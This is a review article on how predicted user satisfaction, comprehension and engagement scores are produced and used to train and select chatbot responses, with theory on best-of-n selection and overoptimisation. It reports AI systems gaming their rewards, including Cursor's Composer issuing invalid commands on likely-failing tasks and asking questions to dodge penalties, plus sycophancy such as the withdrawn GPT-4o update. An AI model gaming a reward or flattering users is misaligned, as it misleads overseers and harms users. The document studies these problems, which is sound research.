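# Predicted user satisfaction and comprehension as feedback signals for AI responses, and how reliable they are

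## The scores, the users' reports and the outcomes they stand for

Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT need to know whether the answers help users, but users seldom tell them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one message in a thousand. Developers therefore use models to predict the reactions they don't get. Such a model reads a response, often with the conversation around it, and outputs a score for how satisfied the user will be, or how likely the user is to understand the response or keep talking. Developers can use the score to revise a draft, train the next version of the chatbot, or decide whether to release that version.

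A predicted score stands in for the user's own report, such as a star rating, which in turn stands in for the *outcome*, meaning what the response did for the user. It may have solved a problem, taught her a fact, or led her to a worse decision than she would have made alone. The score can differ from what the user reports (the prediction gap), and the report can differ from what happened to the user (the outcome gap). Evidence that one gap has closed doesn't show that the other has.

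### Satisfaction, comprehension and engagement

A *predicted satisfaction score* is a model's estimate of how a user will rate, or has silently judged, a response or a conversation. Its target is *reported satisfaction*, the rating or reaction the user actually gives. Predictors that see a whole conversation can use many signs of satisfaction. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) lists compliments and complaints, as well as less explicit signs such as follow-up questions, which can indicate satisfaction, and repeated rephrasing of one question, which can indicate dissatisfaction. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition from research on search engines, in which satisfaction is the user's perceived fulfilment of an information need. By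 this definition, a user is satisfied if they leave with a wrong answer and don't know it, and a predictor that gave the answer a high score has made no mistake.

A *predicted comprehension score* estimates how likely a given reader is to understand a text. It can be compared with *perceived understanding*, which is how well readers say they understood, and with *measured comprehension*, which is how well they answer questions about the text. These two can differ. Google researchers collected versions of all three in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025). A model graded the readability of texts from 1 to 10, while readers answered multiple-choice questions and rated how easy they had found the texts. A readability grade only roughly approximates a comprehension score because it doesn't depend on who is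 reading, so a medical abstract gets the same grade for a nurse as for a bricklayer.

*Engagement* is how much a person uses a system: messages sent, session length, return on later days. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor at Meta that estimates whether a user will return for a new session within six hours. It is less clear what a return means for the user. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI writes that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. It also writes that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find the product useful. Both claims can be true, since they can apply to different users.

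### Measuring the two gaps

Researchers usually express the prediction gap as a correlation, written *r*. It is 1 when two quantities rise and fall in perfect step, 0 when they show no such relation, and negative when one falls as the other rises. Suppose a score has *r* = 0.3 with users' ratings, and take 100 responses, of which users rated 50 above the middle and 50 below. Someone who keeps the 50 responses with the highest scores will have about 30 of the better-rated ones and 20 of the worse-rated ones. Tossing a coin would give 25 and 25. (If both quantities follow a bell curve, the share of good responses in the top half is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, which comes to 60% at *r* = 0.3.)

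Values of that size are common. Wang and colleagues asked users to rate AI overviews, the generated summaries that search engines place above their results, on a five-point scale. On ratings from a commercial search engine, the best method that used only the query and the overview reached *r* = 0.37. Their own method, which also used clicks, viewing times and the user's next query, reached 0.46. By the formula above, that increase would raise the number of good responses in the top 50 from 31 to 33.

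Human judges' ratings can also differ from users' own. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), three annotators read transcripts of conversations with a task assistant and rated them from the user's point of view. Their ratings correlated at 0.70 with one another but at only 0.24 with the users' ratings. Transcripts capture some of a user's reaction, though not all of it. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) found that models could identify dissatisfied users from their messages, scoring up to 15 percentage points above the chance level of 17.8% on a precision measure.

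A *per-response correlation* compares scores and ratings one response at a time. A *model-level correlation* compares their averages over thousands of responses from each of several model versions, and it is usually far higher because averaging cancels out individual moods and accidents. Han and colleagues report a model-level correlation of 0.95 across ten versions. This is good evidence that their score can rank versions by how many hearts they will get, but weak evidence that it can choose the better of two drafts for one person.

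The other distinction is between ranking and *calibration*. A score is calibrated if its values match frequencies, so that users like 80% of the responses that score 0.8. A score can rank responses well without being calibrated. Han and colleagues raised the share of hearted messages in their training data from about 0.1% to 10%. A classifier fitted to such data will output probabilities roughly a hundred times too high unless someone corrects them, but it may still rank the responses correctly. Li and colleagues state that their engagement score supports comparisons and is not a calibrated probability.

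No comparable routine exists for the outcome gap, because the operator of a chatbot rarely learns what happened afterwards. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are concerned with effects that appear days or weeks later, such as less regret, progress towards a goal or more accurate beliefs. They accept that immediate judgements work well where the user can check the result at once, as with code that runs or fails. But for personal advice and hard decisions, they object to using immediate satisfaction as a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for what one cares about.

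Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave each participant one of four versions of the same model. On a benchmark where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the version instructed to put accuracy first scored 81.9%, against 59.6% for the version without special instructions. Participants found this more accurate version less satisfying than any of the others, though the emails they revised with its feedback were not detectably better or worse. The accuracy scores come from the benchmark, not from the participants' own conversations, so the study does not show that anyone was worse off for preferring the other versions. It does show that a version can receive lower satisfaction ratings for reasons other than worse results.

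### Who does the scoring

People use "self-assessed" for three arrangements that have different weaknesses. In the first, a model scores its own draft. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained a model to write a draft, predict the user's reply, and revise the draft if the predicted reply looks unsatisfied, before the user sees anything. In the second, a related model scores the output. In the Google study, one Gemini model simplified the texts and a different Gemini model graded them. The third uses a separate predictor trained on user data, such as the model Han and colleagues use to estimate the probability of a heart.

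*Self-assessment* in the strict sense is scoring by the writing model or a close relative, and its special danger is that the scorer may share the writer's blind spots. A model that has learned a false rule of tenancy law may state it in a response and then approve that response. Favouritism is another danger, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies in which models preferred their own output or that of their own family. A predictor trained on hearts takes its standard from users, which removes that problem but introduces the users' blind spots.

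The scorer is often an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to grade or compare responses. It may be asked to predict satisfaction directly. For example, one prompt in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) has the judge decide whether a user would be satisfied with how a response followed one step of a plan. LLM judges are cheap to run but have known biases. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of how wordy a model was correlated with the raw length of its responses at *r* = 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings of the same samples. A language model can also act as a *simulated user*, which plays the person in the conversation and may also give the rating.

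### Training on a score

In training on human feedback, raters compare responses, and training makes responses like the ones they prefer more likely. Because training uses far more responses than people could grade, developers fit a *reward model*, which predicts human approval, and train the AI to raise the predicted score. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT's model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. These signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and OpenAI has to choose how much weight to give each.

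A score can also influence responses without being used in training. In *best-of-n selection*, the system drafts *n* responses and sends the one with the highest score, so a larger *n* optimizes more strongly for the score.

Before a release, a company may run an *A/B test*, randomly giving some users the new version while the rest keep the old one. If the groups are large, a difference between their averages is due to the versions. The test shows the effect only on what the company counts, such as thumbs-up.

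Optimising for an imperfect score encourages *reward hacking*, which means raising the score through features that do not serve its purpose. For example, if a reward model favours long, confident answers, a model can score higher by writing longer and more confident ones, whether or not they are better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts *sycophancy* as a form of reward hacking. Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts support. OpenAI withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025 for this fault. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy more narrowly, as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt reveals that belief. Sycophancy in this sense is easier to count, but the definition leaves out flattery.

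### An invented example: may a tenant withhold rent?

The tenant, drafts and numbers in this example are invented, but the legal background is real. Nolo's *Sample Letter to Landlord* advises American tenants to give written notice and follow their state's procedures, which vary, before withholding rent. Ohio Revised Code's *Section 5321.09 Landlord application for release of rent* (1990) concerns rent deposited with a court clerk, not rent kept in the tenant's account. In Britain, Citizens Advice's *Withholding rent because repairs haven't been done* warns that tenants who spend rent on repairs without following the procedure risk eviction.

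A tenant has had no heating for three weeks, and her landlord does not answer his phone. She asks an AI system whether she may stop paying rent, and the system writes two drafts.

| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Agrees warmly that nobody should pay for a cold flat; tells her to stop paying until the heating works | Tells her that notice is required first; explains how to send it and what the local procedure demands before she holds anything back |
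| Predicted satisfaction (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Predicted comprehension (probability) | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Rating she would give | 5 | 3 |
| Outcome | The landlord starts an eviction case over unpaid rent | The landlord repairs the heating after the letter; her tenancy is safe |

Draft A leads on both scores, so the system sends it however it weights them. The satisfaction prediction is accurate, since she would have given A the better rating. The failure is entirely in the outcome gap. The comprehension score is accurate too, since she understands draft A completely and would pass any quiz on it, but it doesn't measure whether the advice is good, and A's advice is bad. An engagement score might even count in A's favour later, when she comes back with court papers and many more questions.

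Part of the problem is timing. The tenant gives five stars within a minute, but the court papers arrive weeks later, when she would rate the advice differently. A delayed survey would record her changed rating, but it would still miss the error for another tenant whose landlord never sues and who goes on thinking the advice was good.

The example also understates how useful the scores can be, because it includes only two drafts. A third could open with some sympathy, give B's advice in four short steps, and score nearly as well as A. If another check had already removed A, predicted satisfaction and comprehension would help to pick the version of the correct advice that she is most likely to read and follow. Much of the case for these scores depends on drafts like A being removed first.

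### Which evidence reaches which gap

Theory can show when optimizing for a score makes either gap matter more, but not how wide the gap is in a given product. Studies that compare predicted satisfaction with users' own ratings measure only the prediction gap. Tests of models that judge their own answers can compare the score directly with correctness when the task has a checkable solution, but they measure the prediction gap when the model stands in for a user. Reading tests are unusual because they can measure both gaps, using a predicted score, a reader's impression and a quiz result for the same text.

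Training experiments with simulated users show what a model learns when it is trained to maximize a rating. They use a model's rating in place of a person's, so they assume there is no prediction gap. Live deployments capture real users' reactions, but usually not what happened to those users afterwards. The main evidence on the outcome gap comes from experiments that follow people after the rating and measure their decisions, beliefs or well-being. Usage data is a weaker supplement because the users were not randomly assigned.

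## How the scores are produced and fed back into responses

A predictor's inputs determine when its score is available and therefore how developers can use it. Some predictors use only the conversation so far and a draft that the user has not yet received. Others need the user's next message, or later behaviour such as clicks and rephrased searches. Developers can use only the first kind of score to change a response before the user reads it. If the tenant in the invented example replies "are you sure I won't be evicted?", a predictor can detect the doubt in her message, but only after she has received the bad advice.

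Later signals carry more information. In Wang, Shi and colleagues' method for AI overviews, a language model labels each action the user took after reading as supporting satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither, then gives an overall rating. The prompt forbids simply adding up the labels. That seems wise, since someone who clicks a link below an overview may distrust the overview or just want to read more.

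Users' reactions to past responses can also be used to train a model that predicts satisfaction with a new response before the user reacts. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. A language model labelled each response according to the user's next message, on a scale from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and the researchers trained a reward model on 186,000 of the labelled responses. The reward model needs only the conversation and the response, so it can score a draft.

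### SPUR: a rubric learned from labelled conversations

Lin and colleagues developed SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics) at Microsoft for Bing Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot. The method requires a few hundred conversations that users marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and it uses the language model GPT-4 in each of its three steps.

1. **Extraction.** GPT-4 reads a conversation with a thumbs-up and lists up to three reasons why the user was satisfied, using only what the conversation contains. It does the same for dissatisfaction in conversations with a thumbs-down.
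2. **Condensing.** The reasons are too many for one prompt, so GPT-4 receives them in batches of 100 and writes a rubric of ten items. Each new batch comes with the rubric from the batch before, and the last version is final. There is one rubric for satisfaction and one for dissatisfaction.
3. **Scoring.** For a new conversation, GPT-4 decides whether each of the twenty items applies. If one does, GPT-4 rates from 1 to 10 how much it probably affected the user. The score is the sum for satisfaction minus the sum for dissatisfaction, so it can run from −100 to 100.

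If a user thanks the chatbot (+8), asks a curious follow-up question (+5) and points out an error that the chatbot ignores (−7), the conversation scores 6.

With about 400 labelled conversations to learn from, SPUR reached a weighted F1 score of 75.4 out of 100 on Bing Copilot. F1 combines how many of a method's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds. SPUR classified 77% of conversations correctly, compared with 74% for GPT-4 without a rubric. Two other methods classified about 70% correctly and had an F1 of 58, which is roughly what a program would score by giving every conversation the more common label. The rubric is therefore probably about seven percentage points more accurate than always choosing that label.

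Its advantage is that developers can see where a score came from. All twenty items correlated with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. One dissatisfaction item covers long, complex answers that may overwhelm or confuse the user, so the score partly reflects perceived understanding. A more troubling satisfaction item applies when the user follows the chatbot's suggestions without hesitation or challenge. The tenant who stops paying rent on Draft A's advice would raise the score this way.

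The rubric also has to fit the product. When Lin and colleagues learned new rubrics for three task-oriented chatbots instead of reusing the Copilot rubric, F1 rose by 13% on average. The rubric for a booking chatbot included items such as failed bookings and false confirmations.

SPUR cannot score an unsent draft because it relies on what users write. Its scoring prompt instructs GPT-4 to use the chatbot's responses only as context.

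### UGRO: predicted satisfaction as a reward

In *Unlocking the Potential of User Feedback*, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2023) used predicted ratings directly to train UGRO (User-Guided Response Optimization), a dialogue system for tasks such as booking trains. At the time, ChatGPT was worse at these dialogues than small specialised models, so the researchers used a smaller model, Flan-T5, to write the responses and ChatGPT to judge them.

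Flan-T5 first learned to imitate the responses in a dataset of dialogues. It then wrote its own. For each one, ChatGPT received the dialogue, the response, rating criteria and up to six examples, and it gave a reason and a predicted satisfaction score. Reinforcement learning adjusted Flan-T5 to raise this reward:

reward = *S* − β log [π(*y*|*x*) / *p*(*y*|*x*)]

Here *S* is the predicted satisfaction with response *y* to dialogue *x*. The probability of that response is π(*y*|*x*) under the model in training and *p*(*y*|*x*) under the original imitation model. The second term, weighted by β, penalises the model for drifting far from the original, which makes it harder to score well with strange text.

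Adding the satisfaction reward raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference responses, from 19.2 to 34.3 on a standard set of booking dialogues and from 19.8 to 24.6 on a second dataset. Five annotators rated 50 responses from each of three systems for satisfaction on a five-point scale. UGRO averaged 4.25, and the two rival systems averaged 4.07 and 4.09. The annotators did not rate UGRO without its reward, so their ratings don't measure how much the reward contributed.

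ChatGPT matched the human label 78% of the time, but about 90% of the labels were a 3, so a program that always answered 3 would have done better. It is unclear how such a weak predictor produced such a large gain in overlap. Both models are now several generations old, and newer predictors do better, though their agreement with users is still moderate. The same design is still in use. A language model predicts the rating, so training can proceed without any users.

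### Reading the next message

A simple way to interpret follow-up messages is to count rephrasing as failure and moving on as success. *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics* (Chugh, Mone and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting logged messages this way and training the model to avoid responses that lead to refinements. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses an even simpler method, which scores words such as "incorrect" or "redo" as −1 and "thanks" or "continue" as up to +1. The method shrinks the score if the new message has little in common with the previous one, because the user may not be reacting to the response.

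Moving on is harder to interpret, because a user may change the subject when the answer was complete or when they have given up. SPUR's Copilot rubric lists an abrupt change of topic as a sign of dissatisfaction, contrary to the simple rule that moving on means satisfaction. Peng and colleagues discard most such messages as neutral but count relevant follow-up questions as mildly positive. Users who leave send no signal of this kind. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one of its training datasets, about 6,000 of 20,000 conversations ended after a single response.

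The measured amount of dissatisfaction depends on the classifier. In a sample of 10,000 WildChat responses, Peng and colleagues found that 82% of follow-ups were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used different categories for messages from the same collection and classified about 36% of follow-ups as new attempts at the same request with some feedback. That category includes users who only add a detail, which may explain much of the difference. A developer who treats all refinements as failures will count about twice as many failures as one who counts only complaints.

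Users also complain about correct responses. Peng and colleagues found that people often reacted badly when ChatGPT rightly refused a request, so they used a language model to find these cases and correct their labels. This changed only 572 of roughly 186,000 labels, but the smaller of their two reward models scored the correct refusal higher in 90.4% of test cases with the correction and only 28.5% without it. The correction doesn't cover other correct but unwelcome answers, such as telling a tenant to keep paying rent for now.

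Kleine Buening and colleagues learn from follow-ups without turning them into ratings. In their example, a user asks for YES or NO only, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. The method shows the same model the complaint and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its response. For each word, the training signal is

log [probability with the complaint / probability without it]

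Words that become less likely, such as those in the unwanted explanation, get a negative value, and training makes them rarer. An 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares responses, rose from 49.3% to 51.9% after training on 14,000 real conversations. A smaller model's win rate rose more, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell by about a point.

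Follow-ups can also help with long tasks, where a single reward at the end doesn't show which steps went well. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) credits each user reaction to the steps since that user's previous message, and adds this to a verified result for the whole task. Most of the gain came in telecoms tasks. When the researchers randomly switched reactions between positive and negative, an 8-billion-parameter model lost that gain, which suggests the content of the reactions mattered.

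### DRIFT: training on dissatisfaction

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method around user complaints because they are more common than thanks. Its data came from about 89,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had labelled with SPUR. About 12% counted as dissatisfied and 5% as satisfied.

The method first trains the model briefly on 491 cases in which a revised response had satisfied the user. In each round that follows, the current model writes a new response to replace one that displeased a user, using a prompt that includes the user's complaint and an instruction to improve. *Direct preference optimization*, which trains on pairs of responses without a reward model, then makes the new response more likely and the old one less likely. The updated model writes new responses to the same requests in the next round.

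After two rounds of DRIFT training, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests, rose from 48.7 to 51.7. With a rival method that had the model write both the better and the worse response, the score fell to 46.2 on the same training data. This supports the idea that responses that displeased real users are useful as negative examples. On AlpacaEval 2, DRIFT raised the model's win rate by nine points, but by only three after correcting for response length.

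Nothing in the cycle checks that the new response is better than the one the user disliked. If the user was wrong to complain, the method trains the model to defer to the user anyway. The published gains were measured on benchmarks, so they don't show whether users would be more satisfied.

### Four places to use a score

The simplest use of a predicted score is to withhold a response that the user would probably reject. Cursor, a code editor, suggests a programmer's next edit, and bad suggestions are distracting. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25 on average, so the model earns the most by withholding suggestions with less than a 25% chance of acceptance.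 The production version, which uses a more complicated reward, made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer to reject.

Revising a longer response is usually better than withholding it. The draft-and-revise system of Zeng and colleagues uses a fixed list of phrases to classify each predicted user reply as satisfied or unsatisfied, and the model may revise its response up to three times. The model can also ask the user a question instead, which is better when only the user has the missing information. Google's text simplifier similarly used a model's grades to improve its output.

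In training, a simulated user replied to every draft, including the discarded ones, so the model could learn to predict the replies. The full system solved 79.6% of mathematics problems, compared with 77.8% for the same drafting loop without prediction training, a difference within the margin of error. The clearest benefit was in writing tasks, where the user had to send 3.9 replies per conversation instead of 4.7. The same simulated user took part in training and testing, so it is unknown how well the model would predict real people's replies.

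A predicted complaint triggers a revision, but a pleased reply from the user adds nothing to the reward, which is the result of the task minus a small penalty for the user's effort. This limits reward hacking, because flattery doesn't raise the reward unless it also helps to finish the task.

UGRO, DRIFT and Meta's predictor of hearts all use scores in training. A more cautious approach is to use scores only to choose training examples. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a project to make chatbots more engaging, trained classifiers for many user signals. It kept only two, the chance that the user continues and the chance of a thumbs-up, and used them to pick which generated responses to train on. The paper calls how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning an open question.

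Cursor already trains its coding model, Composer, on rewards derived from users' reactions, and can release a new version every five hours (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). The model learned two ways to avoid penalties. At first Cursor discarded examples containing invalid commands, so the model learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated rewards.

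When deciding whether to release a new version, developers can compare its average score with the old version's, before or during an A/B test. It helps if the decision doesn't rest on the same score that was used in training. Cursor first runs each new version through coding tests and holds it back if it has become significantly worse. In Cursor's A/B tests, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.1%, and edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.3%. The second figure is closer to measuring whether the code works, because programmers tend to remove code that doesn't.

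After a chatbot is released, scores can also show its operators where it is failing. Running GPT-4 on billions of conversations would cost too much, so Lin and colleagues trained small classifiers to reproduce its answers on two rubric items, gratitude and negative feedback, and ran the classifiers on a week of Copilot traffic. Users expressed praise more often through the thumbs button and complaints more often in their messages. A company that watches only the buttons will therefore overestimate how satisfied its users are.

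### The case for predicted scores

Wang, Li and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users give explicit feedback, and note that these users often hold extreme opinions. A predictor can estimate scores for everyone else. If it is trained on ordinary follow-up messages, it can also learn from users who never rate a response.

Paid annotators usually judge responses in place of the users who asked for them. Jin and colleagues argue that annotators judge isolated responses in an artificial setting, whereas users have their own goals and a history with the system. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a standard reward model classified only 52% of Copilot conversations correctly. The test is somewhat unfair, because such models learn to rank responses to the same request, not to give scores that are comparable across conversations.

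Better evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, who compared their reward model with conventional ones on a test where style and length can mislead the scorer. Their model chose the better response 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model. They suggest this is because real users complain about long, wrong answers. Drawing the same amount of training data from ten times as many users also improved the results. On another benchmark, however, the conventional models scored higher.

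Perhaps the strongest argument for predicting the user's reaction is that a prediction can catch a misread instruction or a missing step before the user sees the response. Otherwise, as Zeng and colleagues point out, the user bears most of the burden of a flawed response, because she has to read it, notice the problem and explain it. Prediction helps only with faults that the user would notice, unlike the one in Draft A.

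Finally, people want different things from a response. Jin and colleagues had a language model summarise the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. About 60% preferred expert-level responses and 24% wanted something a beginner could follow. Half wanted full background, while 36% wanted brevity. A single standard for either expertise or length would not suit a large minority of users. The researchers therefore give their reward model a summary of the user's past preferences, use it to rank 64 candidate responses, and train on the best and the worst. Users are usually the best judges of what level of expertise and length suits them.

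## Theory: what happens when an imperfect score is maximised

A developer who maximises a predicted score needs to know how much the user benefits from the increase. The mathematics is simplest for best-of-*n* selection, which sends the user the highest-scoring of *n* drafts. *Benefit* here is a number for how good the outcome is for the user. If the user's rating replaces benefit, the same formulas describe only the prediction gap.

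### Selecting one draft from several

Suppose that score and benefit both follow a bell curve across the drafts a model might write for one prompt, and that their correlation is *r*. Measure each from its average in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. The benefit of a draft is then

*B* = *rS* + √(1 − *r*²) *E*

where *S* is the score and *E* is everything else that affects benefit. *E* is independent of *S*, so choosing a draft for its high *S* leaves the expected value of *E* at zero. If *m*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve, the selected draft has

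expected benefit = *r* × *m*ₙ

A University of Washington table gives *m*ₙ as 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For 16 draws, the integral in Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives about 1.77. With *r* = 0.35, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 drafts therefore raises expected benefit by 0.35 × 1.77 ≈ 0.62 standard deviations. A draft that good is better than about 73% of drafts. A perfect score would raise expected benefit by 1.77 standard deviations.

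Each extra draft helps less than the one before. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper bound on *m*ₙ of √(2 log *n*), which grows very slowly. Going from 16 drafts to 32 raises *m*ₙ from 1.77 to 2.07, and a developer could get the same improvement by raising *r* from 0.35 to 0.41.

The score also exaggerates the gain, because selection favours drafts with positive errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) covers the case where the score equals the true value plus independent noise. In that case, each extra point of score adds only *r*² points of true value on average, or about 0.12 points at *r* = 0.35. As long as the errors are independent noise, though, more selection never makes the expected result worse.

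### Agreement within one prompt

The *r* in the formula is the correlation among drafts for the same prompt. Studies seldom measure it. They usually pool responses to many prompts, some of which are easier than others. A score that reflected only how easy each prompt was would have a fairly high pooled correlation but be useless for choosing among drafts.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the two correlations separately, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four responses to each prompt. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference ratings across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scored response achieved 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved.

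That share should equal *r* under the formula, because the selected draft gains *r* × *m*ₙ out of a possible *m*ₙ. Real ratings don't follow a bell curve exactly, but the prediction fits well for the five judges that Landesberg compared on 500 of the prompts. Those judges are no longer the newest models.

| Judge | Pooled *r* | *r* within a prompt | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
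| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Pooling ratings across prompts also overstates how much the drafts for a single prompt differ. In the 5,000-prompt test, differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference ratings, so there was little variation among the drafts that selection could choose between. With the pooled correlation of 0.47 and the overall spread, the formula gives an expected gain of 0.48 standard deviations from selecting among four drafts. With the within-prompt correlation and spread, it gives about 0.12.

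Part of the weakness came from the score format. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, so two-thirds of the pairs tied. It achieved 61% of the possible gain when it compared two responses directly, up from 21% when it scored them separately. This advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four drafts and a fixed budget. Recalibrating the judges' scores made almost no difference to selection.

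The four responses in the main test came from differently configured models. Best-of-n systems usually draw all their drafts from one model, which makes the drafts more alike. In a pilot that used a single model, the judge's pooled correlation was 0.70, but selection achieved only 2% of the possible gain. The pilot had 24 prompts, so the 2% figure is very uncertain.

### Adding flattery

The errors in the simple model are random. Now suppose that the score rewards something harmful. Let each draft have a quality *Q* and an amount of flattery *F*, independent of each other, with averages of zero and standard deviations of 1. Then let

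score *S* = *Q* + *bF*

benefit *B* = *Q* − *cF*

Here *b* is how much flattery adds to the score and *c* is how much it harms the user. If users like flattery, the score may still predict their ratings perfectly, which leaves only the outcome gap, as with Draft A.

The standard deviation of *S* is √(1 + *b*²), so the selected draft has an expected score of *m*ₙ√(1 + *b*²). A high score comes partly from quality and partly from flattery. For a given *S*, expected quality is *S*/(1 + *b*²) and expected flattery is *bS*/(1 + *b*²). Subtracting *c* times the flattery from the quality gives

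expected benefit = *m*ₙ(1 − *bc*)/√(1 + *b*²)

The table shows the results for *b* = 1.

| Drafts | Rise in score | Change in benefit if *c* = 0.5 | Change in benefit if *c* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | +0.36 | −0.36 |
| 16 | 2.50 | +0.62 | −0.62 |
| 100 | 3.55 | +0.89 | −0.89 |

A developer who sees only the score cannot tell the two cases apart. Inspecting the selected drafts might not help much either, because their quality rises in both cases, by 1.25 with 16 drafts. If *c* = 1.5, flattery rises by the same amount, and its harm outweighs the benefit of the extra quality.

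Choosing the highest-scoring draft raises benefit if *bc* is less than 1 and lowers it if *bc* is greater than 1, and more drafts enlarge the effect. A score that slightly favours flattery therefore still raises benefit unless flattery is very harmful. With *b* = 0.2 and *c* = 1, choosing from 16 drafts raises benefit by 1.39, compared with 1.77 for a score that ignores flattery.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a related result that doesn't need bell curves. Let *A* be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let *U* be the response's rank by score among all the responses the model might write, from 0 to 1. Best-of-n selection changes the share of endorsing responses by

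*n* × covariance(*A*, *U*ⁿ⁻¹)

Here *U*ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that the response outscores *n* − 1 rivals. Selection therefore makes sycophancy more common when responses that endorse the false belief are over-represented at the very top of the ranking. The increase is small if the model almost never endorses that belief without selection.

The researchers tested how often real scores are higher for agreement. For each of many factual questions, they used public reward models to score 64 responses that endorsed a user's error and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing responses scored higher on average. As *n* grew, sycophancy increased on those prompts and fell on the rest. So *b* varies by question, and the same reward model can either reward or penalise flattery.

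The paper also derives the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. In the flattery model, subtracting *bF* from the score leaves only quality. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 drafts then raises expected benefit by the full 1.77, however harmful flattery is. But *F* is hard to measure. A flattery detector is also an imperfect score, so training can exploit its errors too.

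### Gains that turn into losses

In both models above, selection either helps at every *n* or harms at every *n*. With real scores, selection can help when *n* is small and become harmful as *n* grows, if the scores' worst errors are rare. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses.

| Response | How often the model writes it | True acceptability | Score |
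|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad, but with features the score likes | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

For these numbers, the correlation between score and acceptability is 0.88, which would please most developers. One random draft has an expected acceptability of 0.74. Choosing the highest-scored of four drafts raises that to 0.84, mainly by avoiding the mediocre response. With 16 drafts, expected acceptability falls to 0.76, because the bad response appears among them more than a quarter of the time and is chosen whenever it does. With 100 drafts, it falls to 0.47. A test of the score on a few dozen ordinary responses might not have included the bad one.

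Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of responses, then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

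To describe the curves, they measured optimisation by KL divergence, which is how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. (It is the average of the log ratio that UGRO penalises.) With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

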